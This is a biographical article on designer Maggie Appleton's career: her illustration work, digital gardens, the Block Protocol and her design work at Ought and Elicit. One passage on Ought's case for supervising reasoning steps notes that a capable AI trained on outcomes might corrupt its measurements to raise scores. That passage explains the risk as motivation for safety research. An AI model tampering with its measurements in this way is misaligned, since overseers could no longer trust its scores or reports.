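# Maggie Appleton: career from anthropology and illustration to Elicit and GitHub Next

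## Anthropology, illustration and egghead.io, to 2021

Maggie Appleton is a London-based designer, writer and research engineer. Since October 2025 she has been a staff research engineer at GitHub Next, the research arm of the software company GitHub, where she builds prototypes of tools for programmers who work with AI. Much of her work there involves language models and coding agents. A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce text in reply to a prompt. A coding agent is a language model that can write, run and change software with little step-by-step direction.

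Before designing any AI product, Appleton studied anthropology and then spent five years illustrating programming ideas for egghead.io, a company that sells online courses. Most readers know her through her personal website, which she has kept as a public notebook since 2020. Her own writing and interviews are the main sources for her early career.

### Training

Appleton grew up attending international schools in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore, then studied cultural anthropology as an undergraduate in the United States. On her website she describes her college only as a small liberal arts college. AI Engineer's *Maggie Appleton*, a speaker biography for a 2026 conference, is the only source for its name, Whitman College. Whitman, in Washington State, fits her description.

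Her 2012–13 thesis was about the Quantified Self movement, whose members log data such as their sleep, heart rate and mood to know themselves through numbers. Appleton argued that the movement had inherited a Western habit of picturing the body as a machine, even as its members resisted general medical advice by experimenting on themselves. She now calls the thesis mediocre, but she remained interested in metaphor. In a 2019 podcast with her colleague Joel Hooks, *Turning Technical Concepts into Approachable Illustrated Metaphors with Maggie Appleton*, she complained that pictures of programming always end up showing machinery, because people have pictured nearly everything that way since the industrial revolution.

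The degree did not lead to a job, so she turned to freelance design and illustration to pay the rent. She had taught herself Photoshop from the age of 14 on a pirated copy, making desktop wallpapers and icons. In her early twenties she worked with web developers in Vietnam, spent a year in Los Angeles training with illustrators from the film industry, and learned typography and brand design at agencies in Prague. She also took online drawing courses. The Los Angeles year seems to have mattered most for her later work. Film concept artists care about correct perspective and lighting, and they have to invent whole, coherent worlds. She later described drawing the inside of a website in similar terms.

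Appleton planned to return to anthropology through a part-time master's in digital anthropology at University College London, but in September 2020 she wrote in her website's log that she was putting it off for a year because of Covid (Appleton, 2026). Her current biography lists no master's degree.

### The egghead.io years

egghead.io sells short video courses on web programming. Cumby, in *Maggie Appleton*, a profile on the company's site, dates the first commissions to 2015, when Appleton was publishing illustrations of her own JavaScript studies on the side. Appleton gives 2016 as her start, and the two dates fit together if freelance covers came before the full-time post. By 2018 she was art director, and by 2020 she had moved mostly into interface and product design.

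Her early job was to draw a cover for each course, much like an album sleeve, and she made more than 150. She later made longer illustrated notes, including one that shows an API (the channel through which one program requests data from another) as a small robot waiter. As art director, she hired other illustrators and ran workshops in which course instructors mapped their subjects with boxes, arrows and labels. She told Cumby she did this partly because one person could not draw everything that needed explaining.

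Appleton was learning to program as she worked, and she thought her slowness was useful because experts forget which steps were hard. She could not draw a system until she had worked out where every part went, so her drawings tended to include steps that other tutorials skipped.

### From an abstract idea to an image

A course title such as "State Monad in JavaScript" brings no picture to mind, and programming is too young to have many familiar symbols. Appleton therefore used visual metaphors, pictures that explain an abstract idea by showing it as a familiar object or scene. She described her process several times, with small variations.

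Before drawing, Appleton went through the course videos, took notes and listed the nouns and verbs the picture would have to account for. She then restated the main idea in the plainest physical terms she could find, such as "components are containers", and picked the two or three qualities worth showing. She drew JSX, an extension of JavaScript that lets a programmer write page markup and program logic in the same file, as two flavours of ice cream swirled in one cone. The swirl shows the mixing but leaves out how a browser interprets the result, which a separate lesson covered.

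She then looked for a familiar thing that shared those qualities, sometimes by finding metaphors already in use. She told the programming teacher Kent C. Dodds, in *Maggie Appleton Chats About Creating Effective Visual Metaphors*, that she searched large collections of text to see which words appeared near a term like "testing". She also read developers' conversations on Reddit, Twitter and Hacker News, a habit that Cumby likens to an anthropologist's field research. Her other method was to look for parallels outside programming. For a course on reactive programming, in which software responds to events, she asked what else reacts to things and came up with electricity and cars at traffic lights, as she recalled in devtools.fm's *Maggie Appleton* (2024).

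Drawing was the last stage of her process. She collected reference images, made ten to twenty small sketches to settle the composition, refined the best one, built it from geometric shapes in Adobe Illustrator and painted the final details in Photoshop. People usually asked her about the software, but in *How to Draw Invisible Programming Concepts* she compares a good illustration to a layered cake, with metaphor at the bottom, followed by sound drawing, composition, and light and colour, and the choice of app as the cherry on top.

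Her fullest worked example uses a potato plant to explain React, a widely used JavaScript library for building interfaces out of reusable parts called components. A component passes data to the components beneath it in packets called props. Appleton first drew components as boxes inside boxes, since that is how they look in code. Then she kept reading that components form a tree, so she drew a tree with its root at the bottom and its branches going up. She got stuck because data in React flows only downwards, from the root component to its children, and her drawing had the children at the top. Eventually she noticed that everyone else was drawing their trees upside down, with the root at the top.

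In her talk *Drawing the Invisible*, Appleton compares a program to a potato plant, which already grows in a suitable shape. The components are potatoes, the props are the roots that join them, data is water running down the plant, and events such as mouse clicks are nutrients moving up. In her example, a line of text low on the plant shows a count of three potatoes, and near it is an "add" button. When someone clicks the button, the search for the function that does the adding moves up from the button's component, through the navigation component, to the app component at the top, where the function is. The function runs and adds one to the stored count. The new number runs down the roots as water, and the text changes to four.

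This conveys the main point, that the count is kept in one place, requests to change it go up, and the result comes down. It also hides a fact beginners need, that in ordinary React code the button can't call a function two levels above it unless the app component has already passed that function down as a prop, through the same roots that carry the data. Appleton was open about such gaps. She said her metaphors were for a first overview, with detailed code to follow, and she changed metaphors when one no longer fit. To distinguish props from state (data that a component owns and can change), she replaced the potatoes with a fleet of spaceships, some with a commander on board who is responsible for one piece of data.

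### Lakoff, Tversky and the body

The theory behind this came mainly from *Metaphors We Live By*, the 1980 book by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They argue that metaphor organises ordinary thought rather than just decorating language. When English speakers talk about spending time, stealing a few minutes or whether an afternoon was worth it, they reason about time as though it were money. The familiar thing (here, money) is the "source", and the thing it helps to explain (time) is the "target". The metaphor highlights the qualities they share and hides the target's other qualities. Treating time as money highlights that it is limited and countable, but hides the fact that, in Appleton's example, a minute in a freezing shower feels nothing like a minute of television.

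Her rule of choosing two or three qualities puts this idea into practice. If every metaphor hides something, the illustrator should decide what it hides.

She also took from Lakoff and Johnson an account of which sources for a metaphor are likely to work. Embodied cognition is the view that thinking draws on the body and on experience of moving through space. On this view, people grasp abstract things through physical ones they learned early, such as up and down, warm and cold, or inside and outside. In *A Picture Worth a Thousand Programmes*, Appleton (2021) says that people can understand a React component as a container because, as children, they filled buckets with sand and tipped them out. She also treats programming languages as a stack of metaphors laid over electrical pulses, and asks the audience to accept that metaphor and abstraction are roughly the same thing. That is a stretch,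 as she half admits, because software translates JavaScript into machine instructions by fixed rules, while there are no fixed rules for what a reader will infer from a metaphor.

The influence of the psychologist Barbara Tversky is less clear. Her *Mind in Motion* (2019) argues that spatial thinking is the foundation of abstract thought. Appleton was reading Tversky by September 2020 and wrote then that much of the material was familiar because she had long been a fan of Lakoff. Tversky's work seems to have supported a view Appleton already held more than it gave her a new direction.

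The section on space and time in the 2021 talk is probably the part of her work closest to Tversky's subject. It includes timelines for useEffect, a React feature that runs code after a component appears on screen. Small differences in how a programmer writes it determine whether the code runs after every update, only once at the start, or only when a particular value changes. These versions look nearly identical in text, so a programmer has to memorise which is which, but the timelines clearly show when each one runs.

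Appleton's anthropology gave her reasons to question how well bodily metaphors carry across cultures. She pointed out that the idea of time as money belongs to a particular Western history, and that putting the past on the left is a convention some cultures don't share. Hooks recalled that egghead had once used driver's education as an example everyone would know, until someone from another country said they had nothing like it. Appleton told him that the illustrations were difficult to test and that some probably failed to get their meaning across without anyone reporting it. She tried her explanation of APIs on people in her shared studio who knew nothing about programming, but this didn't measure what learners remember.

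### Just JavaScript

The most ambitious product of Appleton's egghead period was a collaboration with Dan Abramov, then a member of the React team. In *What Is JavaScript Made Of?*, Abramov (2019) writes that for years he could build websites but felt "like a fraud" because his grasp of the basics was weak. He came to think that experienced programmers read code differently, using a mental model of what each line does. He wanted to teach that model but couldn't draw it.

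According to *Launching Just JavaScript*, a case study by Skill Recordings, the team that produced the course, Abramov and Appleton met regularly over coffee from early 2018 through much of 2019. Abramov wrote out code, and they tried different ways of diagramming it. Appleton worried that she didn't know JavaScript well enough for the job, so he more or less taught her the language along the way. Abramov also ran workshops at a London coding school where students sketched how they imagined a concept working, which revealed what they had misunderstood. Draft chapters went out by email from late 2019, and the finished interactive book went on sale in July 2021. Appleton's figure of two years' work matches the time from the first emails to the launch, but the project took more than three years if the coffee meetings are included. Abramov wrote the text and quizzes, and Appleton made the illustrations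 and animations.

The course is for people who already write JavaScript but sometimes guess at what their code will do. Its pictures are stricter than the egghead covers, with one shape for each piece of syntax. Values float in space like planets, and variables are wires that point to them. If a variable called *a* points to the number 10, *let b = a* attaches a second wire, *b*, to the same 10. Setting *a* to 0 then moves only the first wire, so *b* still points to 10. Someone who imagined *b* as tied to *a*, the way one spreadsheet cell can follow another, would expect *b* to become 0 too.

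A poor picture of variables misleads learners most when they reach objects, which are bundles of named properties. Many introductions describe a variable as a box with a value inside, which works well enough for numbers. But two variables can refer to one object, and one object can't sit in two boxes. A learner who thinks in boxes will assume that each variable has its own copy and will be baffled when a change made through one shows up in the other. Picturing variables as wires avoids this confusion because both wires lead to the same object. The course's sales page, Just JavaScript's *Explore the JavaScript Universe*, lists this among the questions that confuse even developers with several years' experience.

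The wires and planets also have drawbacks. In *JavaScript Mental Models*, zellwk (2024), who also explains JavaScript to learners, regards the universe as one workable model among several and thinks everyday comparisons are probably easier for most people. Abramov accepted that some readers hated the whimsy. Even so, Skill Recordings reports more than 100,000 email subscribers and over 18,000 copies sold in the first two weeks. Those figures measure appeal, and the better evidence on teaching is smaller and less formal. Abramov went through the quiz answers, rewrote the passages where many people had gone wrong, and eventually saw the same mistakes stop appearing. Because he was changing the text at the same time, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the pictures.

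Appleton left egghead in September 2021, two months after the launch, to lead design at HASH, a company building software for structured notes.

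## The website as a digital garden, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020 Appleton has run her website as a digital garden, a personal site of linked notes that she publishes unfinished and revises over time. Readers can start at any page and follow links to related ones, whereas a blog lists posts from newest to oldest. She may have revised a page from 2020 more recently than one from 2024.

### How the site works

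Appleton labels each post by its stage of growth. A "seedling" is a rough early idea, a "budding" page is one she has cleaned up and clarified, and an "evergreen" is reasonably complete, though she may still change it. She also gives the dates she "planted" and "last tended" each page. An older copy of *A Brief History & Ethos of the Digital Garden* (2020), her best-known essay on the subject, is marked evergreen, planted on 10 June 2020 and last tended on 28 May 2021. Some pages also name an "assumed audience" at the top. For many of the years she mentions, the site shows how many years ago that was.

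On her home page, Appleton divides the garden into four kinds of page. Essays are the long, illustrated pieces. Notes are looser and cover anything from a list of design engineers to instructions for importing academic papers into a note-taking app. Patterns describe recurring ideas in interface design, such as the "command K bar", a command box opened with a keyboard shortcut. The library is a collection of books. She also keeps a separate "now" log of what she is reading and doing, with entries dating back to September 2020.

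In January 2025 she added "smidgeons", entries of a few sentences that mostly link to an article or paper. Appleton (2025) explains in *Interesting links, papers, and tiny thoughts* that she used to post such things on Twitter. In November 2022, when Twitter looked as if it might be dying, she wrote in her log that people should publish on their own sites first and copy the result elsewhere, and that she was working on a Twitter-like stream of her own. A month spent rebuilding the site in December 2024 finally made such a stream easy to add. She moved the site from Next.js, a framework based on React, to Astro, which produces plain web pages and adds JavaScript only where a page needs it.

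### The argument for gardens

In April 2020 Appleton posted a long Twitter thread collecting websites that had moved away from the blog format. She followed it in June with an essay, *A Brief History & Ethos of the Digital Garden*. It traces the term to "Hypertext Gardens", a 1998 essay by Mark Bernstein, one of the developers then working out how to arrange linked text. Bernstein thought that readers got lost among unplanned links, but that a fixed route took away the pleasure of exploring. He saw a garden as somewhere in between. He was writing about website visitors and hardly at all about personal notebooks, so Appleton draws more on his attitude than on his method.

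Appleton gives most of the credit to Mike Caulfield, and she still uses the terms from his 2015 talk and essay "The Garden and the Stream". A stream is anything that arrives in chronological order and soon passes, such as a Twitter feed, an inbox or a group chat. Streams are good for conversation but bad for accumulating knowledge, because new messages bury good older ideas. A garden arranges ideas by how they relate, and it grows slowly. Her example is Wikipedia, where a reader can wander from Bolshevism to celestial mechanics without caring when either page was written.

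Appleton got the idea of a digital garden largely from Joel Hooks, her colleague at egghead and, as she discloses, her friend, who declared in 2019 that his blog was a garden. She also takes some of her history from the writer Amy Hoy, who blames Movable Type, blogging software from 2001, for making newest-first order the norm and ending the era of odd, hand-built home pages.

From existing gardens she drew six principles:

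1. Topography over timelines: themes and links organise the notes, ideally with links that show on both pages they connect, and publication dates are secondary.
2. Continuous growth: no page has a final version, and the author does the research and rethinking in the open.
3. Imperfection and learning in public: authors publish early ideas but must show readers how finished each one is.
4. Playful, personal and experimental: the site's layout should fit its owner's way of thinking and not a standard template.
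5. Intercropping and content diversity: drawings, videos, podcasts and code belong in the garden along with prose.
6. Independent ownership: the author controls the site and keeps its contents in simple formats that will outlast any one company.

Plenty of blogs meet several of these. The real break with blogging is to publish unfinished work and keep revising it.

Other gardeners define the form differently. Deem Journal's *On Digital Gardens* lists eight values, and the first is to think past the history of gardens as places of colonisation and racism. Appleton had taught for years that every metaphor hides something, but she says little about what the garden metaphor hides.

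### One page, still unfinished

In *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects*, Appleton questions what computers have to do with "tools for thought", a phrase that makers of note-taking apps had adopted as a slogan. The term covers software and other aids meant to help people think. She lists twelve examples, including writing, maps, epic poetry, the Socratic method and the songlines by which Aboriginal Australians remember knowledge along a route. All predate digital computers, and most are practices that people teach one another. She observes that even fans of the new apps mostly make videos about practices such as the Zettelkasten, a system of linked index cards that works on paper. She suggests that the apps' makers are really building "computational mediums for white-collar knowledge work".

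She began the page in 2020 or 2021, and its three surviving versions show her improving an argument in public, which is how she describes gardening. In the earliest, about 8,600 characters long, Appleton gives the twelve examples without explanation, leaves gaps for pictures and ends with a bare list of topics. She also wrongly states that everyone who had explored the term at length was some kind of computer programmer. In the next version, about 13,400 characters long, she limits the claim to the thinkers people usually cite and adds some who weren't programmers, including the biologist C.H. Waddington, whose book *Tools for Thought* was published in 1977. The current version, about 29,000 characters long, has a section on Waddington and the philosopher Andy Clark. Clark's view that thinking takes place between brain, body and surroundings supports her case far better than the original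 claim did.

The same page also has gaps and errors. It is still marked "budding", and partway down Appleton warns that everything below is "haphazard, disjointed, and nonsensical". In that part, she has left rows of x's in place of the release dates of two well-known apps, and a bracketed reminder to find evidence for a claim. All three versions date the scientific method to between 1000 and 1400 BCE, presumably a slip for CE. The middle version correctly puts Waddington's book eight years before Howard Rheingold's 1985 book of the same title, but the current version wrongly changes this to seven.

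In November 2022 Appleton wrote that she had been working on the essay forever, which was "kind of the point", since gardeners post "loose skeletons" and flesh them out. She added that nothing made her write like knowing that people were reading the half-baked version. She completed the argument in a talk for a mostly MIT audience, probably in late 2024, using a distinction from David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. A complementary tool leaves its user more skilled when it is gone, as a compass does by making people notice the sun and landmarks. A competitive tool does the work itself, so someone who loses Google Maps is no better at finding the way. Appleton put most uses of AI coding assistants in the competitive group and called for tools that teach existing practices, such as memory palaces, rhetoric and the reading of statistics. The talk's fixed date and waiting audience seem to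 have led her to a conclusion she had not reached in years of working on the essay.

### The case for dated, finished posts

Besides deadlines, another argument for the older way of publishing is that finished posts reach people. In *Digital gardening*, the blogger jmtd points out that most visitors know his site through its blog, partly because feeds deliver the posts to them, while the rest of the site may interest nobody but him. A feed can announce a new post, but someone who read a page in 2021 has little reason to return and see that it has improved. Appleton's site makes some allowance for this, with a "now" log in date order and smidgeons that she introduced as a "stream".

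Changing pages are also awkward to cite. In *Tools for Thought*, slides for a 2026 University of Pennsylvania course, Head and Metaxa credit "Appleton 2022" for counting customs and methods among the tools. That date is sensible for a page she started earlier and has not finished, but a student who looks it up can't tell which sentences were there in 2022. The "planted" and "last tended" dates show when she started and last updated a page, but not what she changed. Wikipedia, her model for a garden, keeps every past version of a page so that anyone can compare them.

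In the garden's favour, a finished post can also be wrong, and its author may never revisit it. Appleton also values the lack of pressure. She told Jorge Arango's podcast The Informed Life in 2023 that writing this way had made her a more critical thinker, and that the research was useful when a related problem came up at work. On balance, gardening suits subjects that change slowly, such as the history of a word, but works badly for news, the subject of her most widely circulated essay.

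### The Dark Forest and Generative AI

Appleton had written mainly about design, programming and notes, but around the start of 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, she turned to the effects of AI on the web. *The Dark Forest and Generative AI* starts from a comparison by Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of Kickstarter, between the public web and a forest at night that seems dead because everything alive is hiding from predators. Online, the predators are bots, advertisers and trolls. Appleton predicts that language models will make this worse, because marketers will be able to publish endless fluent, dull text at almost no cost and readers will start to doubt that any stranger online is human. Writers will then have to prove that they are not machines, which she calls a reverse Turing test. They can do so by writing from particular experience, thinking more originally than a model, using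 slang and in-jokes too new for it to know, getting an institution to certify them, or meeting in person. She dislikes certification and expects to rely more on meeting in person, but she considers that a loss, partly because it will be harder for disabled people, carers and people in remote places.

Appleton (2023) expanded the essay into a talk, *The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI*, and gave it at five conferences between April 2023 and November 2024. She updated the talk with new examples of generated spam and an experiment in which reviewers caught 68% of medical abstracts written by ChatGPT but also flagged 14% of the real ones. She has updated the web page less, and it still contains the claims that ChatGPT was released "a few weeks ago" and that language models cannot consult outside sources. The second claim is no longer true, and she contradicts it in the talk, where she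 describes models that search the web and run code. These claims would be unsurprising in a post dated January 2023, but the page is marked "budding", so a reader could reasonably take them for her current view.

Critics have mostly objected to the essay's framing. The New Leaf Journal agreed with much of her advice but not with the idea that human writers should have to prove themselves. The longest response, wrecka.ge's *against the dark forest*, praises the essay for avoiding hype but finds the forest metaphor a poor guide for anyone who could fix the web. The metaphor makes retreat look like the only choice, even though the worst conditions online come from decisions by a few companies that governments could restrain or rivals could replace. Retreat is also easiest for people who already have jobs, readers and friends, because newcomers still need the open web to find them.

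The objection about newcomers is strong, and Appleton's career supports it, since she met many of her collaborators by writing in public. She partly answers the charge of retreat. In the talk, she blames the people who decide how to deploy generative AI, and asks those building products to protect human agency, use models for small reasoning tasks instead of as sources of truth, and extend people's abilities without replacing them. But this advice is for makers of AI tools and doesn't address the platforms' power.

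### What the writing did for her

*On Digital Gardening* (2024), a paper at the Association for Computing Machinery's hypertext conference, cites both Appleton's essay and her list of gardening tools, alongside Bernstein and Caulfield. This is a small sign of academic influence, as the paper had no recorded citations by January 2025. Her reach among people who build websites is easier to see. MIT Technology Review quoted her in its 2020 article on gardens, and Appleton lists interviews with the BBC's *Digital Human* and the web-development podcast *ShopTalk Show*. In *Web/Digital Gardening*, dktr0, a speaker at the Toronto conference, recalls first hearing the term there, probably in her talk, and deciding at once to take it up.

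In that talk, Appleton says she found friends, collaborators and "wonderful jobs" through writing online. This is her own account, but it is plausible because her site also serves as a portfolio.

In *Gathering Structures*, an early 2024 essay about running events, Appleton also jokes that if you learn in public, "people will assume you're more competent than you are" and invite you to gatherings where you have no right to be. The researcher Andy Matuschak picked up the line in *Work with the garage door up*, and the programmer Simon Willison later quoted it on his widely read blog in April 2026. The joke seems at odds with her garden essay, where she expects unfinished notes to show readers that the author is as mediocre as they are. Perhaps both happen, because a "seedling" label lowers expectations of one page, but a hundred such pages make their author look impressive.

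In January 2026 Appleton wrote in her log that over the past year she had lost "my belief that anything I write matters", and that she urgently needed to find it again. She wrote that AI was changing too fast for her to know what to say, and she doubted that her opinions had any legitimacy compared with those of people inside the leading labs. She planned to start with some easy subjects. Later that month she published a long essay on Gas Town, a system for running many coding agents at once.

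## HASH, Ought and Elicit, 2021 to 2024

Appleton moved from egghead.io to HASH in October 2021 because she wanted to work on tools for thought. HASH was building a note-taking app around structured data, meaning information with labels that a computer can interpret.

HASH started out making simulation software. HASH's *Announcing the Block Protocol* explains that subject experts could rarely turn their knowledge into a simulation without help from programmers and data scientists. HASH wanted people to enter structured information as easily as they type notes in Word, and it hired Appleton to work on open-source design and communication.

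### A protocol for blocks

A block is a unit of content, such as a table or a checklist, that someone can add to a page and rearrange without writing code. The note-taking app Notion had made the idea popular. In *The Block-Paved Path to Structured Data*, a talk she gave for HASH in May, Appleton (2022) complains that every app has its own blocks. Someone who likes one app's equation block can't use it in another. Developers at Notion, Coda and ClickUp had each built much the same board of task cards. Most apps offered 30 to 70 blocks, while a search for React components on npm, a public code library, returned over 64,000 results.

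HASH's Block Protocol was a set of shared rules that would let any block exchange data with any app. Each block declares a schema, a list of the properties it expects and their types. A to-do block, for example, expects tasks with a title, a status and a due date. The app stores the tasks. When a user ticks one off, the block sends the change through the protocol, and the app updates its record if the block has permission. Other blocks can then use the same record, and the block's developers don't have to coordinate with the app's.

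The side effect that most interested Appleton was that people filling in such blocks would create structured data without learning any markup. The semantic web, an older plan to label the whole web in this way, had stalled, partly because people disagree about categories. The widely used schema for a person has a first name and a last name, which doesn't suit many cultures, and in some places an address is a set of directions from the temple. She proposed using schemas that a single company or community could agree on instead. That works within a group, but the protocol was supposed to connect any two apps, and their schemas may well differ. She listed this among the problems for which HASH had only draft solutions.

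HASH's co-founder Joel Spolsky wrote on his blog, Joel on Software, that he hoped the protocol would become a web standard. WP Tavern's *Block Protocol Project Aims to Create Universal Block System* reported early interest from Matt Mullenweg of WordPress, who thought the WordPress editor had the same goal. But the specification was still an early draft when Appleton gave her talk, and she left HASH two months later.

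### Ought and the case for supervising reasoning

Her next employer, Ought, was a non-profit research lab in California whose main product was Elicit, an AI research assistant. Appleton had been using an early version since July 2021. In *Joining Ought*, Appleton (2022) announced in July that she would start at the end of August as the lab's first product designer, and in her log that November she also wrote that she had been there since late August. But on her biography page, *About*, she dates the job from June 2022. August is more likely, since she wrote the announcement and the log at the time.

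Ought wanted to use machine learning to support reasoning about questions that have no clear-cut answer. It expected AI to improve fastest at tasks where success is quick to measure, such as keeping people watching videos. A policy or a long-range forecast may take decades to prove right or wrong, so there is little to train on.

Ought's answer, in *The spectrum* (2022), was to supervise the process of reasoning rather than its outcome. Developers would break a task into steps that people understand, then train and check each step separately, instead of scoring a system's final results and adjusting the whole system to raise the score. Ought's example is someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. They clarify the question, search for papers and check whether each one covers similar people, reports a randomised trial and has an acceptably low risk of bias. They summarise the papers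 that pass, or loosen the question and search again if none do. A reviewer can judge each of these steps without waiting to see what the supplements do.

Ought connected this to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A system trained on outcomes learns to get high scores, and for a capable enough system, corrupting the measurements might be easier than doing the job. Ought argued that a system made of small parts with known roles would have fewer opportunities to do this. Before language models were good enough to test the idea, the lab used people in their place. The founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, describe these experiments in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast. One person read a whole text, and another who had seen much less of it had to evaluate the first person's work.

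Elicit tested the idea with real models. Its co-founder, commenting online as stuhlmueller in *My notes for managees at Ought*, called it a bet that breaking tasks down might be a safer way to train powerful AI, if it could scale as well as training a system end to end. That condition is far from certain. Ought acknowledged that end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and performed much better. It also acknowledged that neural networks always rely on outcomes to some extent, so even a clear chain of steps has parts that nobody fully understands.

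When Ought presented its plans on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked whether better reasoning tools would also help careless organisations and speed up AI development. Ought replied that careless people would reason better with Elicit than without it, and that if the tool was useful enough to speed up AI research, it would be very useful for safety research too. The second reply is weak, because helping both kinds of research equally doesn't put safety ahead. Ought said it would focus on supporting safety researchers, but admitted it wasn't yet doing this well.

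Appleton mentioned alignment in her log as the lab's long-term purpose, but her reasons for joining were mostly practical. She thought Elicit's search results were about as good as Google Scholar's, with the advantage that Elicit showed why it had returned each paper. She had never worked on machine learning and arrived with a long reading list.

### From a question to a table

Elicit began as a forecasting assistant. The founders told Latent Space that they turned to research after finding that reading was mainly what slowed down people who wanted to make predictions. On the sign-up form, people overwhelmingly gave their reason for coming as literature review, which means finding and summarising everything published on a question. The strictest form is the systematic review, which may take about five people over a year. They narrow perhaps 10,000 papers down to a few hundred or fewer, then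 copy the important details of each into a spreadsheet.

In the version Appleton worked on in 2023, a researcher typed in a question, such as how creatine affects cognition, or uploaded papers. Elicit took papers from Semantic Scholar, a large academic database, and listed them in a table. A language model summarised each abstract as it related to the question. The researcher could then ask Elicit to extract particular details from every paper, such as the number of participants. The researcher could also use ordinary sorting and filtering, for example by number of citations, to help remove weak studies.

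Elicit answered questions about a paper by combining conventional code with a series of small requests to language models. As Appleton explained in ShopTalk Show's *Language Models, AI, and Digital Gardens with Maggie Appleton*, the system found the paragraphs that mentioned the subject, looked for relevant sentences, ranked them and returned the best ones. This process applied Ought's theory on a small scale. Selecting sentences first also meant the system could show them to the reader, which addressed the design problem that a language model on its own can't reliably identify where an answer came from.

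Appleton needed that link because the answers were often wrong. She told ShopTalk Show that accuracy was above 90% for most answers. At exactly 90%, a table with 100 papers and five details for each would contain about 50 errors, none of them flagged. She saw her job as making every answer easy to check, so the interface pointed to the exact quotation behind it. The team was also considering letting researchers go through the papers one by one and mark each as reviewed.

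By April 2024 Elicit also flagged answers for which the model's confidence was low, so that researchers could check those first. One of the Latent Space hosts had tried something similar and found that the confidence levels models gave were made up. The founders replied that Elicit's were fairly accurate, and that they sometimes used a second model to evaluate the first one's answer.

Variable output was harder to fix through the interface. Early models tried to answer the researcher's question even when the abstract didn't contain an answer, so the team trained one to follow written rules for a good summary, including that everything in it must come from the abstract. Elicit also employed a full-time evaluation team to grade answers by hand. Even so, AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, reports that Elicit's results have varied when people repeated a search, and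 that the accuracy of its extracted data differs between fields. A larger share of the papers it found were relevant than in the searches behind completed reviews, but it missed more of the relevant ones. Some of these studies may concern later versions than the ones Appleton worked on. A quotation beside each answer helps a researcher spot mistakes in the table, but doesn't help them notice papers missing from it.

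### Squish Meets Structure

Appleton turned this experience into a talk for designers, *Squish Meets Structure* (Appleton, 2023). In it she calls language models "squishy", a bodily metaphor like those she had used to explain programming. She means that they seem grown rather than built, and that even their makers find out what they can do by experiment. Conventional software has structure, in that the same button runs the same functions every time and a programmer can trace a fault. She complains that designers put squishy systems behind interfaces that people associate with predictable ones. In her example, someone asks ChatGPT several times for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, and each time it invents a different person and a different time.

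She doesn't want to get rid of squish altogether. A tool for writing poetry needs more of it than a tool for extracting data from papers. Designers can adjust the amount, for example by changing the "temperature", which sets how randomly the model chooses words. When she turned it up to 2 and asked for books on architectural history, the reply soon became gibberish.

For serious research, her main recommendation is the method used at Elicit. If someone asks GPT-4 about the side effects of magnesium supplements, it produces a plausible list with no sources. Appleton would instead search Google Scholar, have a model rank the papers by relevance, and filter them by citations. She would then use the model to answer smaller questions, such as what dose causes each effect, and to summarize the findings. She calls these single-purpose uses of a model "tiny reasoning engines". She concedes that the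 result might not look very different, but a person could inspect each step's inputs and outputs. That makes errors easier to locate, although what happens inside each step is still hidden.

Her interface example is a blank text box labelled "Magic AI" that supposedly does anything. Users have to work out what it is for, what it can do and how to phrase a good request, which Appleton considers the designer's job. In one of her own prototypes, the user highlights a passage and picks from a short list of specific commands. On ShopTalk Show she argued that designers should write the prompts behind such tools themselves, because a team that spends a week on a prompt will usually do better than a user with five minutes. This advice suited Elicit, whose main users wanted help with the same well-defined task. It is less convincing for general-purpose tools, since people can use a blank box for things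 no designer thought of.

### From non-profit to company

In September 2023 Ought spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought (2023) said that its independent board had sold the intellectual property to the new company, after an outside valuation, so that Elicit could raise money and expand. Most of the staff moved to Elicit. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years.

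Appleton gave the reason more bluntly in her log, writing that the lab had struggled to get enough charitable funding to hire people and grow the product. She compared the change to what OpenAI and Anthropic had done, although Anthropic was never a non-profit. Elicit announced $9 million in its first round of investment, led by the venture capital firm Fifty Years, and kept Ought's mission of scaling up good reasoning.

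The change removed a safeguard that Ought had recently cited. When the forum commenter suggested putting safe design ahead of commercial success, Ought had replied that a non-profit had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. Elicit's investors now expected a return. In February 2024 Elicit argued that safety and commercial success can support each other, because some safer AI systems are also immediately valuable to companies. That is plausible for a research tool, whose customers want to check its answers, but it is less reassuring about safety work that no customer would pay for.

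*Leaving Elicit*, by Appleton, is the main source for Elicit's growth during her time there. She writes that it grew from 10,000 to over 250,000 monthly users, and from no revenue to over $1 million in under four months once it began charging. Other figures are consistent with hers. Ought reported about 1,500 monthly users for 2021, Elicit reported over 200,000 in September 2023, and a Latent Space host mentioned the $1 million figure in April 2024. ChatGPT came out three months after she started, and public interest in language models rose sharply, so it is hard to know how much of the growth was due to the design. According to *AI for research & decision-making*, Elicit's home page in late 2026, over 5 million researchers trust the product, which now includes an agent that gathers evidence and produces reports with citations.

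### The only designer

Appleton was Elicit's only designer throughout her time there. For eight months the company also had no product manager or front-end developer, and she helped cover both jobs. She recalls slogging through machine learning papers and designing a hundred prototypes, and says much of the work was stressful. The team released its rebuilt product in 2023 although they were still embarrassed by it, and Appleton spent her mornings fixing its many small flaws.

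Appleton had expected the job to involve laying out sidebars, choosing accessible colours and writing clear error messages. She did all of that, but spent far more time defining problems, checking that they were real, testing solutions with users and writing down the reasons for each decision. The work led her to see design as "a reliable process for identifying and solving problems", which the designer then has to explain to others.

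She decided to leave in April 2024, though she said she still believed in the product and the team. Her first reason was the time difference. Most of her colleagues were in California, eight hours behind London, so when she got stuck there was often nobody awake to ask. The second was too little work in person. She flew over every two or three months and spent more than 88 hours on planes, but felt that a few hours of video calls a day couldn't build the trust and shared understanding a new product needs. The third was that she had no senior designer to learn from or to criticise her work.

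Moving to San Francisco would have solved the first two problems but not the third, since Elicit had no other designers in California either. She refused to move because London was her home, she found San Francisco's inequality upsetting, and she objected to the idea that everyone in the field had to live there. Her last day was in June 2024, before a research residency at Ink & Switch and a job at Normally, a London design agency.

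## Prototyping work and GitHub Next, 2024 to 2026

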